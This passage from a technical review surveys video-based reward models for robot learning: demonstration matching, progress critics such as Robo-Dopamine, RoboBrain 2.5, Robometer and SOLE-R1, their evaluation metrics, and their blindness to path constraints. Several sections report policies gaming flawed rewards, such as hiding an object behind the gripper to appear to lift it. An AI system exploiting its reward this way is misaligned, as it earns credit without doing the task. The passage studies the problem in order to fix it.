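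The image encoder must then distinguish one moment of a task from the next, which requires more than recognizing the objects. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) found that DINOv3, a recent image encoder, gave similar scores to frames of a drawer opening whether they were close together or far apart, and trained its own encoder instead. For the humanoid, Huey and colleagues had to train a network on 9,038 images to predict joint positions, because pretrained encoders gave rewards too noisy for any of the matching rules. That network mistook a falling humanoid for an upright one, so they added a second network to detect unfamiliar images. Kim and colleagues report that their reward model had difficulty detecting when a screw was turning.

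The agent also has to be able to reach the demonstrated states. A video of a human hand opening a fridge gives a robot few frames it could match closely, and Huey and colleagues leave demonstrations by a different body to future work. Whole-clip matching has an advantage with such demonstrations, although RoboCLIP's agents only came close to finishing the tasks. A video generator might supply a demonstration by the right robot. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares 16 frames of the agent's behaviour with 16 frames of a generated video as whole clips. *NIL* (2025) compares a generated video with the agent's step by step and also measures how much the outlines of the two bodies overlap.

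The policy needs memory as well. Huey and colleagues give their policy the fraction of the episode that has passed, which they describe as a practical trick. This works if the agent usually reaches each subgoal at about the same time. After a fumbled grasp, the elapsed time would overstate the agent's progress.

Demonstrations can also be used to check the model that judges success, rather than to define the movement. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to judge whether a video shows success. On a nut-assembly task, an agent trained with the unadjusted judge earned increasing reward but never succeeded. To prevent this, they cut a few labelled demonstrations off at every possible step and search for an instruction that makes the judge accept as few of the unfinished clips as possible. The agent doesn't have to copy the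 demonstrator's movements to earn this reward, but it gets no guidance until the episode ends.

The training results provide less evidence about ordered goals than the counterexamples do. Success in these experiments depends on where an object or an arm ends up, or on completing furniture steps that are physically possible in only one order. Unlike the button example, none of the tasks can be done in two orders with only one counting as success. Better scores therefore show that ordered matching guides an agent well towards a result, but whether it can enforce an arbitrary order in training remains untested.

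Ordered coverage does not enforce path constraints, even with a perfect encoder. If the demonstration shows a robot fetching a spoon without touching the bowl, an agent can match every image in order and still brush the bowl between two matches. The frames showing the touch go unmatched, and unmatched frames do not lower the reward. Step-by-step matching and time warping would penalize those frames, but only as much as any other small departure from the video.

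## Tests on recorded robot attempts: reward models that read video

Matching an attempt to a demonstration requires a new demonstration for every task. A progress reward model avoids this requirement. It learns from a large collection of robot videos to estimate how far an attempt has advanced towards a goal stated in words. Researchers can test the model on recorded attempts before a robot practises with it. These recordings include dropped objects, stalled reaches and collisions, which the controlled tests of encoders mostly left out.

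### Training a score to rise

*Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) starts from CLIP's image and text networks and fine-tunes them on captioned robot videos. The image network encodes 12 frames separately. A transformer then takes the caption embedding and the frame embeddings, in order, and outputs a score for each time step. The method does not use cosine similarity to compare the video with the caption, because embedding them separately lost too much information about whether the task was complete.

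Training combines two objectives. The first is the usual contrastive one. The second penalizes every fall in the score during a successful episode. If Sₜ is the score after t frames, the penalty is

Σ max(0, Sₜ − Sₜ₊₁)

For example, scores of 1.0, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.8 give a penalty of 0.3, because the score falls once, from 1.4 to 1.1. Only the first objective uses failed attempts, as extra wrong videos for each caption.

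Alakuijala and colleagues used the scores to train simulated arms on 25 Meta-World tasks. Every arm also received a signal when it succeeded. They compared success rates after as much training as the hand-written reward needed to solve each task. With a scorer trained on Meta-World videos, success averaged 78%, compared with 58% for the success signal alone. On six tasks that a scorer had not trained on, the averages were 72% with its scores and 41% with the success signal alone. RoboCLIP reached 50% on those six tasks after fine-tuning on the same videos.

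The scorer transferred less well from other robots. After training on recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection from many laboratories, it raised the 58% only to 63%, and both figures have a standard error of 4 points. But on tasks the arms solved both with and without the scorer, they learned about twice as fast with it.

In a test on finished trajectories, the scorer picked the one success among six attempts at an unfamiliar task 80% of the time, compared with 46% for RoboCLIP and 17% for guessing. These comparisons are between whole networks, so they don't isolate the effect of the second objective. Alakuijala and colleagues report that adding that objective helped, but they judged this on 19 test scenes.

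Those scenes were created in response to the caption shortcut, which made ordinary retrieval scores a poor measure of how well a model followed a task. In each of the 19 scenes, the arm starts from the same position among the same objects but grasps a different object in each video.

A network that receives frames in order can avoid the second objective's penalty by raising its score with every new frame, whatever the frame shows. The contrastive objective discourages this, because the score would also rise during failed attempts, but a test with only successful videos may not reveal the problem.

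### A model that only counts time

The most common test of a progress model has exactly this gap. Value-order correlation is the rank correlation between a model's progress estimates and the order of the frames. For n frames without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between frame i's position in time and the rank of its estimate. A value of 1 means that the estimates rise throughout, and −1 means that they fall throughout.

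Suppose a robot arm drops a cup while moving it to a shelf. The table compares an accurate estimate of progress with the output of a model that ignores the images and counts frames.

| Frame | What happens | Accurate estimate | Frame counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arm reaches the cup | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | It lifts the cup | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | It drops the cup | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | It lifts the cup again | 0.6 | 0.8 |
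| 5 | It puts the cup on the shelf | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The counter's ranks match the frame order, so its correlation is 1. The accurate estimates rank frames 2 and 3 in reverse order, so their correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The counter would also score 1 on a video in which the arm never moves.

Some studies use the Pearson correlation, which compares the values and not just their ranks. The counter still scores 1 because its estimates rise in equal steps.

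Shuffling the frames before the model receives them prevents this kind of counting, because the model then has to infer from the images which moment came later. GVL, a method that prompts a general vision-language model for progress estimates, shuffles frames for this reason. Shuffling makes the task a test of visual understanding, but on successful videos it still doesn't measure whether the model can recognize a failure.

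### Playing an attempt backwards

The large progress models of 2025 and 2026 belong to the third family in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, models trained to estimate progress. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains its model on pairs of moments from more than 100,000 trajectories. The model receives the instruction, images of the start and the goal, and images of a "before" and an "after" moment, usually from several cameras. It predicts how much closer to or further from the goal the "after" moment is.

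The training label is called a hop. If progress goes from Φ₁ to Φ₂, where 0 is the start and 1 the goal, the hop is

- (Φ₂ − Φ₁) / (1 − Φ₁) for an advance, the share of the remaining work that the robot has done;
- (Φ₂ − Φ₁) / Φ₁ for a setback, the share of the completed work that it has undone.

A change from 0.6 to 0.8 is a hop of 0.5, and one from 0.6 to 0.3 is a hop of −0.5. Applying hops one after another keeps the running total between 0 and 1, whereas adding up raw changes could push it outside that range as errors accumulate. The method averages this running total with two other estimates, one from comparing the current moment with the start and one from comparing it with the goal.

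*RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), from the RoboBrain team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, builds the same kind of estimate into a general model for robots and adds a reversal test. The team plays each video forwards and backwards and computes a value-order correlation for each direction. The reverse score is high if the estimates fall as the robot appears to undo its work. A model that always estimated progress from "before" to "after" would score 100 forwards and −100 in reverse.

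Each cell in the table gives the forward score first and the reverse score second, both multiplied by 100. The RoboBrain figures are for the version trained on Moore Threads chips.

| Dataset | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | RoboBrain 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (real robots) | 81.36 / 58.70 | 90.02 / 15.91 | 87.36 / 87.48 |
| DROID (real robots) | 90.57 / 44.15 | 91.45 / 15.29 | 93.67 / 89.26 |
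| Galaxea (real robots) | 88.86 / 35.34 | 88.76 / 10.03 | 94.58 / 94.54 |
| EgoDex (human hands) | 80.48 / 50.15 | 78.12 / 22.79 | 80.67 / 81.12 |
| LIBERO (simulation) | 98.42 / 76.31 | 96.97 / 19.19 | 98.88 / 98.91 |
| RoboCasa (simulation) | 67.89 / 34.28 | 77.91 / 10.71 | 98.54 / 99.58 |

Gemini scored highest on LIBERO, with 98.42 forward and 76.31 in reverse. On the other five datasets, its reverse scores ranged from 34.28 to 58.70. GPT-5.2 scored lower than Gemini in reverse, but higher forward on three of the six datasets. Both general models seem to give later images higher progress scores partly because they come later, which raises their results on forward tests.

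*RoboBrain 2.5* had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of question in both directions, while the general models had only prompt instructions. The gap therefore reflects training on this format as well as any better understanding of the tasks.

A model that scores each image separately can also pass the reversal test, without using motion or order. Suppose its score rises steadily as a drawer closes. Playing the video backwards leaves each image's score unchanged, so the scores now fall steadily and the reverse correlation is perfect. The prompt even includes a picture of the goal for comparison. The test does catch a model that bases its scores on elapsed time.

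### Turning progress into a reward

A model can estimate progress well and still give a robot the wrong incentive. Suppose the reward at each step is the change in progress, Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, as with the delta reward in *MineDojo*. With a discount factor γ, they leave something behind:

Σ γᵗ(Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ) = −Φ₀ + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …)

The second part rewards the robot for staying in states with high estimated progress, so it may wait near the goal rather than risk the last step. Tan and colleagues instead use γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ, whose discounted sum over a long episode is −Φ₀ whatever the robot does. They add a reward of 1 when estimated progress reaches 0.95. On three real tasks, average success was 85.0% with this reward and 41.3% without the correction. Without it, robots tended to stop in states that were nearly good enough.

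The correction makes the dense reward harmless, but the final reward of 1 depends on the same progress estimates, so the robot still receives it if the model mistakes an unfinished insertion for a finished one. Tan and colleagues tested for such errors with 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. A third of the attempts were successful, a third partly successful and a third failed. Their model classified the outcome correctly in 92.8% of cases with several cameras and 83.9% with one. GPT-5 also scored 83.9%, and general models often counted near misses as successes.

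Across eight real tasks, robots trained with the full method succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 68.0% for another method that rewarded only success. The other method also used a different learning algorithm, so the reward model may not account for the whole gap. In simulation, final success rates were nearly the same (81.0% against 79.9%), but the progress reward reduced practice episodes from 560 to 395.

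### Comparing one attempt with another

A reward has to rank different attempts at a task, but the order of frames within one attempt gives little information about how it compares with others. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore also trains on comparisons between attempts. It starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a general vision-language model, and trains it on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people.

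The model receives an instruction and two eight-frame videos. A special marker after each frame of the first video collects information, from which one small network estimates progress and another estimates whether the task is complete. Each of these markers can access only the current and earlier frames, so the estimates can serve as rewards during practice. A last marker, after both videos, can access the instruction and all the frames, and predicts which attempt fits the instruction better.

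For a successful demonstration, the progress label is simply the fraction of the video that has passed. Nobody has to give a failed attempt such a label, because the model learns from it by comparison. The pairs come from three sources:

- A successful and a failed attempt at the same task, or two attempts with different human scores.
- Videos of two different tasks, where only one fits the instruction.
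- A successful video and a copy in which part of the movement runs backwards.

Both videos in a pair always have eight frames, so that the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

Liang and colleagues tested their model on 976 attempts from three institutions, in scenes that neither it nor the models they compared it with had trained on. They measured ranking with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.64 means the model ranks 82% of the pairs correctly.

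| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's τ | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Adding comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Adding comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The last column is the average difference in final reward. τ doubles but the value-order correlation hardly changes, so a researcher who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the comparisons made no difference. RoboReward, the strongest competitor on ranking, reached a correlation of 0.88 and a τ of 0.50.

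The two measures can rank models differently. On RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and corrections, a Qwen3-VL model fine-tuned on that collection had a correlation of 0.727 and a τ of 0.102. Robometer, which was not trained on RoboFAC, had a correlation of 0.652 and a τ of 0.436.

Better ranking also helped robots learn. A policy already trained on many tasks succeeded at a new task in 4 of 20 trials. After practice with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded in 17 of 20, compared with 11 of 20 after practice with RoboReward's. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

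Liang and colleagues also trained a robot on a two-step task. A vision-language model split the instruction into steps, and a program moved to the second step when Robometer's output indicated that the first was complete. The success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. The program, which was outside the reward model, kept track of which step came next, much as a reward machine would. The result supports using a video model to recognize completed steps, but is not evidence that the model keeps track of their order.

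### Written reasoning over a window of frames

In these experiments, Robometer trained policies that already had some skill. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, in which robots begin with random actions and learn from the model's reward alone, without demonstrations of the task or signals of success.

SOLE-R1 receives the goal, the first image, a window of recent frames and its own previous estimate of progress. It writes a short explanation of what has changed and what remains to be done, then estimates progress as a number from −100 to 100. The previous estimate acts as a small memory, so in the red-then-green task, a value of 50 could in principle record that the arm had pressed red, even after the press had left the window. Schroeder and colleagues did not train or test SOLE-R1 on a task that requires this kind of memory.

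The training videos include many kinds of mistake. In simulation, the program inserted random actions into good demonstrations and calculated true progress from the distances between gripper, object and goal. For real videos, it reversed short segments and labelled them as lost progress. Other language models helped write the explanations. A second stage of training rewarded SOLE-R1 for accurate numbers, because the number is such a small part of each response that ordinary training gives it little weight.

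The robots attempted 40 tasks, 34 in simulation and 6 on a real arm. With SOLE-R1, they succeeded at least 50% of the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. With Robometer and the other reward models that give no written explanation, success rates were close to zero outside Meta-World. This is compatible with the good results from Liang and colleagues, whose policy already succeeded sometimes and so gave the reward model successes to recognize. A random policy must first learn to approach the object.

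Schroeder and colleagues also compared each model's progress estimates with what the robots achieved. With GPT-5 and Gemini, many robots found ways to earn a high score without doing the task, for example by hiding the object behind the gripper so that the model judged it to be lifted. SOLE-R1's failures more often involved a low, flat score that gave the robot nothing to learn from.

A review of 100 attempts across all the models supports this result. Imagined success was the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures, 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 9% of SOLE-R1's. SOLE-R1's most common error, at 34%, was missing a brief event such as first contact or the release of a latch. These percentages are rough because the 100 attempts were spread over several models, but the difference between 42% and 9% is large.

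Missed events matter especially for motion goals and path constraints. Running the model less often than the robot acts leaves the same gaps as skipping frames. The 40 tasks provide little evidence about how these gaps affect such goals and constraints, because almost all of the tasks concern where something ends up, such as a drawer, a lever or a ball. An episode counted as a success if the task's condition held at any moment, however the robot brought it about.

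### The right result by the wrong path

A robot can reach its goal and still behave unacceptably. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2024), Guan, Zhou and colleagues investigated video-language models as critics for catching undesirable behaviour. The models available then are now several generations old, but the question is still relevant.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that current reward models still give too much credit to such behaviour. They tested the model from Robo-Dopamine, GVL with GPT-5, and ReWiND, a network trained on successful demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them. The videos came from RoboArena, where people run robot policies on tasks of their choice, score each attempt from 0 to 100 and explain which of two attempts was better. Tian and colleagues added up each model's rewards over an attempt and checked how often the totals ranked two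 attempts the same way the person had.

The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, 60% to about 65% for reorienting objects and pouring, and 52% to 62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%. Adding up rewards may lower agreement somewhat, because it favours robots that wait in a nearly finished state, but that does not explain why agreement is so much lower for tool use than for placing.

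Two examples are directly relevant to path constraints. In a recording from their own laboratory, a robot has to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models give high rewards and their estimates keep rising. In the other, a robot pours nuts from a cup onto a plate and spills some beside it. The scores from GVL and ReWiND keep rising as the nuts fall.

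These are single videos, so they show that the error occurs but not how often. The lid example is still informative because the instruction forbids the collision, so the models did not have to guess an unstated preference.

The collision, unlike the spilled nuts, may leave no trace in the last frame. The rising score for the lid may even be a correct estimate of progress, because after the collision the lid is still getting closer to the table and less work remains. The labels used in Robometer and Robo-Dopamine measure how far a successful demonstration has advanced. They have no value for an attempt that is nearly finished but has already violated the instruction, and training the same model to estimate progress more accurately would not add one.

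### Whether recordings of bad behaviour help

Tian and colleagues blame the training data. Collecting recordings of failed attempts takes time and can damage robots, and laboratories that train by imitation usually discard the ones they have. They therefore call for researchers to release recordings of failed, clumsy and even dangerous attempts, create better artificial failures, and develop benchmarks that measure fine differences in behaviour.

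In their own experiment, they add examples of failure to GVL's prompt instead of retraining a model. They compare written descriptions, drawn from RoboArena evaluators' comments, with descriptions accompanied by real videos, and then add reward labels for each moment. They report that real videos of failure improved agreement with people and reduced serious false approvals. This is evidence that the examples help in a prompt, but it doesn't show what training on them would do.

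The Robometer experiments test this more directly, with mixed results. Adding failed attempts raised τ from 0.54 to 0.64 in the new scenes, and from 0.74 to 0.92 in a smaller simulation experiment. But the larger gain in the new scenes, from 0.31 to 0.54, came from comparisons that used no failed attempts, so a model can learn a good deal about distinguishing success from failure through artificial contrasts.

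Reversed videos seem to be a poorer substitute once a robot's training can exploit errors in the reward. Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 on expert videos with reversed segments but without the simulated mistakes. Robots trained with this version found many more ways to score highly without doing the task, such as hovering near the object. A reversed video shows a skilled robot undoing its work, and an unskilled robot reaches quite different states.

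None of this shows that training on failure data will teach a model path constraints. In most of Robometer's comparisons between good and bad attempts, the better attempt is the one that completed the task. Such pairs train the model to score completion higher, but not to score a clean success above one in which the robot struck a bowl. If a dataset counts both as successful demonstrations, both receive the same progress labels. Robometer also trains on human scores from RoboArena, which are an exception because an evaluator can mark an attempt down for a collision.

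The comparison objective could work unchanged with more suitable data. Each pair would contain two attempts with the same result, one careful and one in which the lid touches the bowl, and the label would favour the careful one. These pairs would also make a good test, similar to IsoVRBench's method of changing one property of a generated video at a time. Pairs with the same steps in a different order, as in ViSTa, would test whether the reward model detects the order of subtasks.

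Robometer's sampling would still make it hard to enforce a path constraint. At each moment, the model receives eight frames, always including the first and the current one. If it runs at every step, the collision frame is the current frame once, and the score can drop. Later samples may leave that frame out, so the score can recover. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their model has limited memory of particular past events and that they did not train it to recognize dangerous states. They suggest a separate output for safety. To enforce a path constraint, the program would have to store a warning from that output until the end of the episode, just as a reward machine stays in its failing state.
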